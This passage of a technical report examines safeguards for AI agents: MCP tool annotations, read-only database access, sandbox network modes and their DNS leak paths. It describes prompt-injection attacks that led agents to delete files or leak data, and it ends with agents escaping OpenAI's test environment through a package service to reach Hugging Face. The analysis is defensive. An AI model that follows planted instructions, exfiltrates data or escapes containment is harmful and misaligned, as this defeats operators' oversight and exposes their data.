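The last three rows show that the hints convey little about danger. Suppliers set destructiveHint on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a value that gave a host any information, and removing the dominant publisher barely changes that figure.

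A smaller study, Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), found even fewer hints. Of the 2,766 tools it examined from 195 servers, 58.8% had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and the other 122 annotated none. This suggests that annotation depends mainly on the developer's habits or the template they started from. But developers don't always copy the same values to every tool. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 76.7% of the servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of values.

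Both studies recorded only what suppliers declared. A tool with no hints may be perfectly safe, and one with all four may be mislabelled.

### When the server and the host each leave the check to the other

The specification recommends, using the word "SHOULD", that there always be a person who can refuse a tool call. It doesn't specify which program has to ask that person. The host can show a prompt before it passes on a call. The server can also question the user through a mechanism called elicitation, but only if the host can relay the question.

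Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured both sides by reading source code. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They then sorted destructive tools into five tiers according to what the server does by default:

| Tier | Server's behaviour | Estimated share (95% interval) |
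|---|---|---|
| T0 | Has no confirmation and no destructive hint | 70% (43–88) |
| T1 | Sets the destructive hint but never asks | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| T3 | Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The estimates come from 1,000 code repositories in the official registry, made up of the 200 most popular and 800 drawn at random. A program searched them for tools that looked destructive. Two language models from different companies classified 366 of the results, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools. Two people who labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers chose the same tier for 58. But when the researchers had every tool in 40 repositories listed, they found that the search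 program had missed 83% of the destructive ones.

Yao and colleagues corrected their estimates to account for the missed tools. The split between T0 and T1 remains very uncertain, but the combined estimate is less so. Across the two categories, 90% of destructive tools (interval 82–95%) had no server-side confirmation.

The researchers also examined 41 popular open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents. By default, seven asked the user before ordinary tool calls and 32 had no approval step. Codex used the annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code, another coding agent, let a language model decide. A destructive hint made no difference in 39 of the 41, because the software either asked anyway or never asked.

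One server in the registry can delete an entire database. It asks the user for confirmation first, but proceeds if the host can't relay the request. The coding agent Cline and the chat application LibreChat don't relay such requests by default, and they don't show prompts of their own either, so an agent using this server through either one can delete the database before anyone can refuse. Another server, for the mapping program QGIS, has confirmation turned off by default because its developers expected hosts to handle it. A server can't detect whether the host has already asked the user, so its developer has to guess.

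Yao and colleagues paired the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 full applications among the hosts. In 60.7% of the pairs, no person had to approve the call. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%. Both figures describe default settings, although operators can turn approval on, and they weight every application equally, although some have far more users than others. They therefore don't measure the share of real deletions that go unapproved.

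The researchers also tested what agents would do without an approval step. They asked agents to delete one note from a list, and planted an instruction in the list to delete a second note, which contained tax records. Four of five low-cost models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. On a server that set only the destructive hint, every attempt succeeded. When the server required a confirmation value, the models often supplied it themselves, even if the planted text hadn't mentioned it.

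Better use of the hints could eliminate most unapproved pairs. If every host relayed servers' questions, the share of unapproved pairs would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because so few servers send any. If every host instead asked before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. That remainder involves destructive tools wrongly marked read-only or non-destructive. It is the closest these studies come to measuring false hints, but the figure is rough. Including the tools that the search program missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts, while the models that classified the tools counted some reversible actions as destructive.

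The drawback would be many more prompts. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which an application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Claude Code's users already approve almost every prompt, and adding many needless ones would probably make people read them even less carefully.

### Hints or contracts

While annotations were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it.

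The maintainers defend this arrangement in the March 2026 blog post. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to believe their annotations, and can use them to decide which calls need confirmation. A policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call, can combine a hint with other evidence, so the hint doesn't have to be right every time. The maintainers also acknowledge that a supplier can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files, and that an annotation on one tool can't capture the risk of combining tools, such as one that reads private email and another that can send data out. To guarantee that data can't leave, they recommend network controls or sandboxing.

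The maintainers propose a test for new annotations. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, it is a contract, and some other layer of the system should enforce it. By that test, readOnlyHint is already a contract wherever a host uses it to skip approval, because an untrue hint removes the only check. The maintainers come close to conceding this when they write that a host can't act on the hint from an untrusted server.

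Trofimov and Novikov think the hints are also too coarse. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The host can use idempotentHint to learn whether a second attempt would be harmless. If it would not be, no hint explains how to check whether the first payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov want suppliers to declare this information in reusable contracts, as part of a broader model of tools' effects. Shi and colleagues want registries to check descriptions against code before publication. OpenAI already requires correct annotations in app submissions and may reject an app whose descriptions are unclear.

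Contracts would be more useful, but somebody has to write and check them, and about half of the tools outside the dominant publisher's collection have no hints. Until that changes, whether a hint warns or reassures matters more than who supplied it. A host can safely act on a warning from anyone, because a false warning causes only an unnecessary prompt. It can rely on a reassurance only if the supplier is both honest and careful, since Shi and colleagues point out that descriptions also go wrong through neglect.

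A read-only hint from such a supplier can help an operator choose which tools to review first and which calls can skip a prompt, if a mistake would be tolerable. If the company with the sales agent wrote its own reporting tool, it could reasonably let the agent call that tool all night without asking anyone. It should still give the tool a database account that cannot change records, so that the database refuses the write if the hint is wrong.

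## Read-only access to a database

Limiting the database account's permissions is one of four ways to make an agent's access read-only. The other three apply earlier, before the database checks those permissions. An agent that uses an MCP server first picks a tool from the server's list. If the tool accepts queries, the agent writes one, usually in SQL, the standard language for databases. The server can inspect the query's text before passing it on. The query then runs in a transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as one unit, and the database checks whether the account has permission for each command.

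| Enforcement | What it rules out | Who has to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the write tools | Calls to the tools that the server has withdrawn | The server's developers, who decide which tools write |
| Checking the query text | Queries that the checker recognises as writes | The checker's developers, who must anticipate every way to write |
| Read-only transaction | Commands that the database classes as writes | The database's developers, and whoever controls the setting |
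| Account without write rights | Changes that the account has no permission to make | The database's developers, and the administrator who grants permissions |

### Hiding the write tools

The MCP server from the database company Couchbase starts in read-only mode by default. In this mode, according to Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode*, the server withdraws a dozen tools for inserting, deleting and reorganising data. The server from Neo4j, another database company, has a similar mode, but the operator has to turn it on.

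Removing a tool works if the tool does only one thing, such as deleting a document. It can't make a general query tool safe, because the same tool runs both reads and writes, so Couchbase keeps its query tool and separately blocks queries that modify data. It also tells operators to treat the whole read-only mode as an extra layer of protection, and calls the database's own permissions "the authoritative boundary".

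Whoever builds a read-only mode also has to decide which tools it covers. Supabase hosts databases and related services such as file storage. When it added a read-only flag to its MCP server, it recommended the flag to people who "don't want to risk AI modifying" their database. The flag ran SQL queries through a read-only account but did not restrict many other tools. Supabase disclosed in its instructions that an agent could still create projects and branches (separate copies of a database for development).

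In September 2025 Supabase accepted a contribution from diksipav (2025) that disabled every other tool that makes changes. The Supabase documentation now lists eleven disabled tools, including one that pauses a whole project and one that merges a development branch into production. The flag has kept its name, but an operator who set it in August 2025 got quite different protection from one who set it a year later. Some users wanted less protection, and one complained under the contribution that they would like the agent to propose changes to the database's structure, with confirmation, while its ordinary queries stayed read-only.

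Neon, which also hosts databases, had a read-only mode that did nothing. Its server had a filter that removed the write tools whenever a value called `readOnly` was true, but the code that checked each user's credentials always set this value to false, as Neon's *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026) explains. Users who granted an agent only read permission still gave it tools to create projects and delete branches. A separate setting that should have forced read-only mode had no effect either.

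Neon corrected this on 14 January 2026. The fault would have been easy to miss, because reads work the same way whether or not the filter is on. Someone had to check the list of tools or try to change something to notice it. In its notes, Neon now instructs its developers to test every login method and search the code for hard-coded access levels. The corrected server still allows writes unless the user's credentials or settings restrict it. Users can also choose which database account runs the agent's SQL, according to Neon's later instructions.

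### Checking the text of a query

A server with a general query tool can check each query and reject any that would write to the database. It has to interpret each query exactly as the database will, including queries that use features the database's developers add later.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes an MCP server for the PostgreSQL database. The server checked queries against a list of forbidden inputs, but the list was incomplete. AWS's security notice *CVE-2026-85787* (September 2026) warns that a crafted query could change data "beyond the read-only scope". An attacker could do this without logging in, by planting the SQL in content that a legitimate user then submitted through the server.

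AWS fixed the list in version 1.1.7, but in its notice it recommends a dedicated database account as the strongest control. The account should have only the permissions the server needs, so that the database enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". The list can stay as a second layer. This order of priority seems right because a text check can catch an agent's honest mistakes and return a helpful error message, but one omission is enough to defeat it.

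### Opening a read-only transaction

The database already has to interpret every command, so it is in a better position than an outside checker to recognise a write. In PostgreSQL, a read-only transaction refuses:

- commands that add, change or delete rows, unless the table is temporary
- all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands, which change the database's structure
- commands that empty a table, edit comments, or grant and revoke permissions
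- commands that would execute any of the above.

The PostgreSQL manual page for *SET TRANSACTION* describes read-only mode as "a high-level notion of read-only" and warns that the database may still write to disk. The 2003 manual for PostgreSQL 7.4 contains almost the same warning.

PostgreSQL's developers have never fully agreed on what "read-only" means. In 2006 Tom Lane described its purpose as preventing changes that other transactions can see. Developers discussed the question again in January 2020, when Robert Haas reported in *our checks for read-only queries are not great* that the database allowed six kinds of CREATE and ALTER command that it should have refused according to its manual. The check relied on a list of forbidden commands, and developers who added new commands had forgotten to extend it. Haas replaced the list with code that has to classify every command, so a developer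 who leaves one out should notice on the first test.

In the discussion that followed, Peter Eisentraut, who had added read-only transactions in 2003, suggested that a command is read-only if it would not change an export of the database. Haas found that this rule explained nearly all of the existing behaviour. Under this rule, a maintenance command that rewrites an entire table on disk is read-only, because the rows stay the same. A command that changes the server's configuration is also read-only, because an export doesn't include the configuration, but Lane thought this conclusion was silly.

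Haas also imagined a function, a small program stored in the database, that launches a satellite. He wrote that the launch would change the world permanently, but that there was no reason for a read-only transaction to block it, because the launch doesn't write to the database. Stephen Frost replied that people who start a read-only transaction usually want to be safe and change nothing. The software behaves more as Haas described, though an operator surely expects something closer to Frost's reading. The developers adopted Haas's code without settling the disagreement, and Frost (2020) regretted that users therefore could not know what to expect.

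Another weakness is that read-only status is a setting, and a program that writes its own SQL may be able to change it. This matters more for agents than it did for people. Arye (2025), in *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, asked PostgreSQL's developers for a connection that stays read-only whatever the agent sends. Arye pointed out that the agent usually controls the queries but not how the connection is set up, so the restriction belongs in the connection.

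Eisentraut (2026) objected that read-only mode is "a transaction property, not an access control system", and that anyone who wants to control access should use or improve the permission system. Others in Arye's discussion wanted both read-only mode and permissions. Andres Freund noted that administrators sometimes need to stop all writes briefly, for example before a shutdown, and that rewriting everyone's permissions for this would be impractical. Jack Bonatakis suggested first clarifying "the intended guarantees" of any new feature, since some people might expect it to block maintenance commands and others might not.

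In April 2026 Google added a read-only setting to its hosted PostgreSQL service. Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL release notes* (2026) describe it as "non-circumventable". The setting is "off" by default. "On" makes a session read-only until someone turns the setting off, while "locked" makes it read-only until the session ends, and nobody can reverse it before then. Only "locked" fits Google's description, and an operator has to choose it.

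In a Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only session, the database stops issuing new transaction IDs, which it needs for any change to data (Google Cloud, *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions*). Some side effects don't need an ID, so the session also blocks maintenance commands, links to other databases, user-defined functions, and built-in functions with side effects. An administrator can allow particular functions again, and the guarantee then depends on that choice too.

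Even these stricter modes differ in how they treat the NOTIFY command, which sends a message to other programs connected to the database. Google's mode blocks it, while a read-only extension from pgEdge, a company that sells PostgreSQL software, allows it. If another program starts a job whenever it receives such a message, an agent could start that job with pgEdge's extension but not in Google's mode.

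### Using an account without write rights

With the fourth method, the database rejects a write because the account lacks permission, and the agent can't get around this by changing a setting. For an agent that only needs to read, AWS recommends an account that can connect, find the relevant tables and read them. It also advises forcing every transaction on that account to be read-only. The account should not be an administrator's, because those accounts can bypass rules about who sees which rows, read stored credentials and disconnect other users.

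Arye called setting up such an account cumbersome, and Jelte Fennema-Nio, another participant, noted that PostgreSQL has no simple way to copy an existing account with only its read permissions and keep the two in sync. These difficulties are good reasons to want a better tool, but they hardly justify giving an unattended agent an employee's full account.

Permissions also have a gap that Morland (2026) considers impossible to close even in principle. An administrator can create a function that runs with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. This can let staff record a complaint, for example, without general access to the complaints table. But such a function can write even when a read-only account calls it. The account's own permissions don't show everything it can change, so the administrator also has to check which functions it can call.

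In reply, Bruce Momjian (2026) agreed that permissions were the right level of control for read-only sessions, but was less sure that they were strict enough. For example, a read-only account may still be able to create temporary tables. PostgreSQL's designers had assumed that anyone with an account deserved some trust, and an agent connected through MCP might deserve none.

A company can also point the agent at a replica, a copy of the database that receives its updates from the original. Bonatakis hoped that people building read-only agents would do this, but doubted that they always would. A replica accepts no ordinary writes from users, and heavy queries slow down the replica instead of the database the business relies on. But it contains the same confidential data.

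### What a read can still cause

A query can have side effects even if all four methods work as designed. Functions cause the most varied ones. A query can call a function while fetching its results, and the function may send a message or contact another system. Google's examples of built-in functions with side effects include ones that cancel another user's query or end their session. These would not change any sales records, but they could interrupt someone's work.

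A database can also pass a query on to another database, which gives the agent indirect access to the second one. PostgreSQL has an extension that links servers in this way. Until a change described by Fujita (2025), the extension always opened a read-write transaction on the remote server, even when the local transaction was read-only. Read-only access to the first database therefore did not guarantee read-only access to the second. In September 2026, Fujii (2026) reported several cases that the change did not handle properly and proposed that the developers deal with them before releasing PostgreSQL 19.

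Reading also takes locks, which block other users' conflicting operations. In PostgreSQL, a transaction that has read a table holds a lock on it until the transaction ends. Other users can normally still read and edit rows, but they can't truncate the table or run a command that rewrites it. If the sales agent reads the sales table and then spends an hour drafting its report with the transaction still open, an engineer's planned upgrade that rewrites the table has to wait.

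Temporary tables and large sorts take up disk space, and a badly written query can keep the processor busy for minutes. Neo4j describes a read-only user as a foundation and adds limits on time and number of rows, partly to keep the system responsive.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, documents a read-only mode with an even narrower scope. It applies to people or programs connected to an agent, and it protects only the agent's state, the information the agent keeps between messages. Cloudflare's *Readonly connections* gives the example of an order-processing function that emails a confirmation, charges the customer and then records the order in the agent's state. On a read-only connection, only the last step fails, so the customer is charged for an order the agent has no record of. Cloudflare advises developers to check permissions first or to update the state before the other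 steps.

### The records that reading leaves behind

Reading a database usually creates new data somewhere else. For example, AWS offers an MCP server with a read-only option for Valkey, a program that stores data applications need quickly. According to AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage*, the server writes every tool call to a log file, with the operation, its parameters and the result. So if an agent looks up a customer in read-only mode, the customer's details end up in a file in the working folder of the program that runs the agent.

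The database's permissions don't protect the log file. Anyone who can open its folder can read it, possibly including other agents that work there. If the company deletes the customer's record at the customer's request, the copy in the log remains until someone clears it, and perhaps longer in a backup.

Logs may also leave the company. According to Neon's notes for developers, two outside services, one for analytics and one for error reporting, track every tool call. An operator would need to find out whether those records include the text of queries, since a query can be sensitive even without its result. For example, anyone reading the log could see that someone had searched for a named employee's sick leave.

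Even in read-only mode, agents can use a tool on Supabase's server to retrieve logs from the database, the login system and other services. This is reasonable for debugging, but an operator who restricts which tables an agent can read may overlook that some of the same information appears in the logs.

Companies still have reason to keep logs on. AWS offers its log as a way to see what an agent is doing, and without a log a company may never learn what an agent read. The company should decide who can open the log and when to delete it, and treat it as carefully as the data copied into it.

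### Reading and then sending

In 2025 researchers at General Analysis showed how an agent could leak data from a Supabase database, as described in Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). They put instructions into a text field that an outsider could fill in. When a developer's agent read the field, the instructions directed the agent to fetch private data and write it into a field that the outsider could see.

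Willison acknowledges that read-only mode would have stopped this leak, because the data left through a write to the database. He calls the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Read-only mode removes the third element if the database is the only way out. Willison still sees an "enormous risk" in connecting an agent to a database through a read-only server.

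The protection disappears once the agent has another way to send information. Suppose the company lets its sales agent email the finished report. The agent reads customer records, which its account permits, and one record contains a planted instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction and emails the list. The database has not changed, and all four methods have worked as designed, because they check only whether a command would alter the database and not where the results go.

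To reduce the risk of prompt injection, Supabase's server surrounds query results with text that discourages the model from following instructions in the data, but Supabase warns that this is "not foolproof". It tells users not to connect the server to production data, and to use read-only mode if they must connect it to real data. It also recommends reviewing each tool call, which is little help when an agent works unattended.

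Such a company can reduce what the agent can leak by limiting what it can read. The weekly report needs sales totals by region, so the agent's account could have access only to a table of those totals. The company could also fix the email's recipient in ordinary software, so that the agent writes the report but cannot choose who receives it.

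## A cloud "Sandbox" mode that still resolved names: Amazon's code interpreter

An agent asked to total a week's sales by region will often write a short program to do it, because language models make mistakes in long calculations. That program might contain errors or carry out an instruction that someone hid in the sales data. On an employee's computer, it could reach the company's files and the internet, so many companies rent a hosted code interpreter, a service that runs an agent's programs on a cloud provider's machines.

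AWS announced a code interpreter in July 2025 as part of AgentCore, its set of services for running agents. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, written for the preview version, says agents can use internal data in isolated sandboxes "without exposing sensitive data or compromising security". The interpreter can process files of up to 5 GB from S3, Amazon's storage service, and a session can last eight hours, so few people would watch a full-length one.

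### Three network modes

AWS's *Resource management* lists three settings for what the code can reach:

- Sandbox mode provides "limited external network access to AWS services", and the code can use S3.
- Public mode lets the code use the internet.
- VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's virtual private cloud, a private network inside Amazon's cloud, where the code can reach the customer's databases and internal services.

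In 2025, AWS still promised in its documentation that Sandbox mode provided "complete isolation with no external network access", according to CSO Online's *AWS Bedrock's 'isolated' sandbox comes with a DNS escape hatch* (2026). An operator who read that would reasonably conclude that only the results could leave the sandbox.

Customers who knew AWS's earlier code interpreter had another reason to expect this. In the forum thread *Bedrock Agents Code Interpreter Execution Environment?*, the accepted answer was that sandboxed code could not connect to AWS's own services either. The new product kept the word "sandbox" but allowed access to storage.

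### Why looking up a name sends a message

People and programs usually refer to computers by names such as example.com, but networks deliver data to numeric addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses. A program sends the name to a server called a resolver, which finds the address. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it asks other servers, ending with one that belongs to the domain's owner or to a company acting for the owner. That last server receives the name and sends back an answer.

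A lookup therefore carries information out of a network and brings some back, even if the program never connects to the address it learns. The URL in a GET request can also carry data out. A firewall that blocks every ordinary connection doesn't prevent lookups from carrying data out if the program can still use a resolver that answers for any name. The program has only transitive access to the outside server through the resolver, as it might through a service that downloads software packages, but that is enough to send a message. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the operator would have to confine the resolver too.

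DNS lookups are easy to forget because they normally happen in the background, before the connection the user wants. Someone who tests a sandbox by trying to open websites will see every attempt fail and may conclude that no data can leave.

### What AWS promised and what it changed

BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code in Sandbox mode could still look up public DNS names, and showed that data could leave through these lookups. It reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced it and released a fix in November, but withdrew it two weeks later because of technical problems, according to Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter*.

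In December AWS told BeyondTrust that it would not attempt another fix, because the lookups were "intended functionality". It changed the documentation instead and later publicly thanked the researcher, Kinnaird McQuade, for prompting the clarification. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026. About five weeks later, it added a note saying that AWS had taken further steps and that data could no longer leave through DNS.

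| Date | AWS's description of Sandbox mode | Lookups of outside names |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "Complete isolation with no external network access" | Allowed |
| November 2025 | Unchanged | AWS released a fix, then withdrew it |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | "Limited external network access", with DNS allowed | Allowed |
| Late April 2026 | No announcement of a change | Blocked in outside tests |

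Suppose a company had selected Sandbox mode in September 2025 and never changed the setting. If the November fix worked while it was in place, name lookups by the company's agents would have been open, then blocked, then open, then blocked again, all under a setting called "Sandbox".

The December wording change made the description accurate. But it could only help customers who reread the documentation, and those who had already read about "complete isolation" had little reason to. The software didn't alert them either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that during BeyondTrust's tests, the environment continued to indicate that network access was disabled.

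### Amazon's reason and the critics' reply

An AWS spokesperson told CSO Online that Sandbox mode provides network access "exclusively to Amazon S3", and that DNS is on so that S3 operations succeed. AWS seems to have counted only connections as network access, so it treated DNS lookups as just part of reaching S3. Most customers would say that a message had left the sandbox if a lookup carried it to a stranger's server.

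AWS's reason justifies allowing some lookups, since programs find S3 by name. It doesn't explain why the code needed to look up names unrelated to Amazon, and AWS later blocked those lookups while keeping S3 available. The withdrawn fix suggests that this was harder than it sounds, and AWS may have had customers whose programs would have broken.

Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, said customers had to understand that Sandbox mode "does not provide complete isolation". He advised them to list all their interpreters and move any that handled critical data to VPC mode. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of Acalvio, argued that controls at the edge of a network are "architecturally insufficient" for environments where agents run code. He recommended planting decoys, such as fake credentials, that would raise an alarm when an agent used them.

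Varadarajan's conclusion is too broad, because BeyondTrust found a gap in one control and AWS eventually closed it with a better control of the same kind. Acalvio also sells decoys. Decoys can help an operator discover a leak, but they may raise the alarm only after some data has left.

The damage a leak could do depended largely on permissions. The interpreter runs with a role, a set of permissions for using other AWS services. Infosecurity Magazine reports that BeyondTrust found the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could include read access to every S3 storage area in the customer's account and full access to the account's stored passwords and keys. A developer who believed the code was completely isolated might not have worried about such a broad role.

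### What remains open

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the network modes on 26 April 2026 in Amazon's Frankfurt region. In Sandbox mode, outside names such as google.com no longer resolved. The names of four AWS services resolved, but only S3 accepted a connection. This was one person's test in one region, but it agrees with the note added four days earlier by BeyondTrust, which had no obvious reason to favor AWS.

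AWS has published less about the change. Its current description no longer mentions DNS, and AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* have no entry about it through November 2026. The phrase "limited external network access to AWS services" does not confirm that outside lookups are blocked, because AWS's earlier statement about S3 also implied this while those lookups were still open. An operator who depends on the block should ask AWS to confirm it, or repeat the test regularly.

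Sandbox mode leaves access to S3 open by design. Many AWS customers keep data there, so an outsider can use S3 as well as the company. If the interpreter's role lets it write to a storage area that an outsider can read, data can leave even when Sandbox mode works as AWS describes. Gebala considered this possible in theory but did not try it. Claude Cowork's allowlist had a similar weakness because it included a service where strangers also had accounts. Network settings can't prevent this on S3, so the company has to restrict the interpreter's role, for example to the one storage area that holds the week's sales figures.

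### VPC mode and the compliance check

Customers who followed Soroko's advice had to configure more themselves. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, an interpreter in VPC mode has no internet access by default and can reach only resources in the same private network. The customer decides which of those to allow and whether to add a route to the internet.

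Gebala's private network had no such route, and attempts to connect to outside servers failed. Outside names still resolved, because the resolver Amazon supplies to private networks answers for any name by default. Gebala then added a DNS firewall, which filters lookups, and allowed only Amazon's names. Outside lookups then failed too.

In late April 2026, then, a company that moved from Sandbox mode to VPC mode without adding a filter would have reopened the path it was trying to close. Gebala reports that AWS had recommended using the filter with VPC mode after a second security company, Palo Alto Networks, published similar findings about Sandbox mode. Soroko's advice to the press in March mentioned only VPC mode.

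Companies that require a private network can also check their interpreters automatically with AWS Config, which compares a customer's settings with a chosen standard. AWS's rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks an interpreter as non-compliant if its mode is Public or Sandbox. Since January 2026, administrators have been able to write policies that require interpreters to use approved private networks.

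The rule is correct about Sandbox mode, which doesn't place the interpreter in the customer's network. But a company could easily take "compliant" to mean that nothing can leave. The rule checks the mode but not the resolver, so Gebala's interpreter would have passed before and after the filter was added. The rule also covers only interpreters the customer has configured. AWS supplies a ready-made one too, and Gebala found that it was missing from the list a script would use to find a company's interpreters.

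### How other suppliers define "no network"

Vercel and E2B, two companies that rent out environments for running code, call the environment itself a "sandbox", and it has full internet access unless the customer restricts it. AWS also uses the word in a second sense, for Nitro Sandboxes, which it launched in November 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes them as running each workload in its own small virtual machine with a separate kernel, the core of an operating system. Keeping workloads apart on a shared computer is a different guarantee from keeping data off the network.

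Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* (2026) offers three modes. The default allows everything, the middle mode allows only the domains and addresses that the customer lists, and the strictest "denies all outbound network access, including DNS". AWS's description left unclear whether DNS was blocked. Vercel's page dates from a month before BeyondTrust published its findings, and says only that the strictest mode reduces the chance of a leak.

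E2B customers can control internet access with an on/off switch or with lists. Turning the switch off has the same effect as denying all outbound traffic. With lists, the customer can deny everything except certain domains, such as a site that supplies exchange rates. When a customer allows a domain this way, E2B also opens access to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS resolver, so that programs can look up the domain's address.

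This exception covers all traffic to that server, not just lookups. It doesn't appear in the customer's list of allowed destinations, and adding the server to the list of denied ones doesn't block it. E2B documents all of this, and customers can remove the exception by supplying an empty list of DNS servers.

Code can still reach allowed websites without a resolver. E2B's firewall reads the site's name from each web request and makes the connection itself, so the program only needs some address to send the request to, and the customer can store one in a file. This is more evidence that a supplier can let code reach a few named services without letting it look up every name on the internet.

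| Setting | Connections it allows | Names it lets the code look up |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Sandbox mode, April 2026 | S3 | Amazon's |
| AWS VPC mode, April 2026 | The customer's private network | Any, unless the customer adds a filter |
| Vercel's strictest mode | None | None |
| E2B with the internet switched off | None | None |
| E2B with a list of allowed domains | The listed domains and 8.8.8.8 | Any, unless the customer removes the resolver |

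The first two rows show what Gebala observed, and the other three show what the suppliers promise. Customers can't reliably check those promises with a simple connection test. E2B warns that a blocked connection can look successful from inside the sandbox, because its firewall has to accept a connection before deciding whether the destination is allowed. E2B recommends looking for a reply from the destination instead. In Gebala's private network, a simple connection test would have missed an open path.

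### When an empty list did not mean "none"

An operator may try to block all network access by leaving the list of allowed domains empty. This failed in sandbox-runtime, the open-source program behind Claude Code's sandbox. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the program did not properly enforce its network restrictions when this list was empty. Sandboxed code could then make requests outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

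An operator who allowed one harmless site would have been better protected than one who allowed none. The notice attributes the flaw to a logic error and gives no further detail. Programmers often make this kind of mistake because an empty list can mean either "nothing is allowed" or "nobody has set a rule". E2B's system uses both meanings. An empty list of DNS servers blocks them all, but an empty update to a running sandbox's network settings deletes every rule the customer had set. Since E2B allows internet access by default, such an update would presumably restore access that the customer had blocked.

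Even a correctly enforced empty list covers only Claude Code's shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, MCP servers and hooks (commands the user has set to run automatically at certain moments) run outside the sandbox. An agent whose shell commands have no network access can therefore still send out search terms through an MCP server's web search tool.

### Changing the mechanism, the words or the choice of modes

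Anthropic changed the mechanism, which was the obvious choice because an empty list was clearly not meant to allow requests. Operators who install the new version get the behaviour they expected without having to read anything.

AWS first changed its description of Sandbox mode and then, in spring 2026, changed how the mode worked. It had also pointed customers to VPC mode as a stricter alternative, though VPC mode was stricter about DNS lookups only with a DNS filter. Changing Sandbox mode itself was much better for customers because the fix reached all of them, including those who had never heard of BeyondTrust. By then AWS had already replaced the description that misled them, and it could have announced the change as an improvement.

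Vercel offers a clearly defined stricter mode but leaves the default open. E2B does much the same with its switch. For customers who use its lists, E2B relies on written guidance, backed by a setting that removes the resolver. Open defaults are defensible for products that developers use to download packages and call outside services, but they leave the choice to the operator, who has to know to consider DNS separately before looking for the setting.

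The company with the sales agent could use Vercel's strictest mode without giving up much. Vercel lets customers change the mode while a sandbox is running, so the company could load the sales figures and any software the agent needs, close the network, and then run the agent's code. The code could not look anything up overnight. When the company collects the totals in the morning, it should still check them before emailing them to anyone, because data can also leave through the output file, which no network mode covers.

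## Isolated, but with a shared package service: OpenAI's test environment

Loading software before closing the network works only if the agent needs nothing else later, but agents that write code often need more. Most programs depend on packages, which are pieces of code that developers share through public registries on the internet, and an agent may not know which ones it needs until it is halfway through a task. OpenAI faced this problem in the environment where it trains and tests its models. It kept many agents off the internet but let them install packages through an internal service. In July 2026, agents used that service to escape the environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

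### How OpenAI designed the environment

OpenAI described the design in a technical report in August 2026. Each training or test run had its own container, a separate environment with its own files where the agent could run commands and programs. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. It intended some runs to have no internet access or tools. Others could install packages, or browse through WebCache, a service that provided centrally controlled access to web content.

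The containers got packages from Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory downloaded packages from the public registries and kept copies for later requests. OpenAI chose this setup because it was more reliable and reduced the agents' direct contact with the outside. This exception to the isolation was sensible in itself, since the alternative was to let every container contact the registries.

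OpenAI wanted its controls to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic, connections to forbidden destinations, and network activity that nobody could trace to a particular model. None of these risks involves one agent contacting another.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages. A week later it added that the test had not given the models "direct Internet access". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, explains that most agents were also "meant to remain isolated from one another". The word "isolated" therefore covered two separations, and the package service undermined both:

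| Separation OpenAI intended | Enforcement | Path through the package service |
|---|---|---|
| Between one run and another | A separate container for each run | Agents could leave notes there for other agents |
| Between a run and the internet | No direct connection from the container | The service had its own internet connection |

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous security work, because it wanted to measure the models' full capability. That is a reasonable way to run such a test, but it left OpenAI more dependent on the test environment to contain the models.

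### How separate runs exchanged notes

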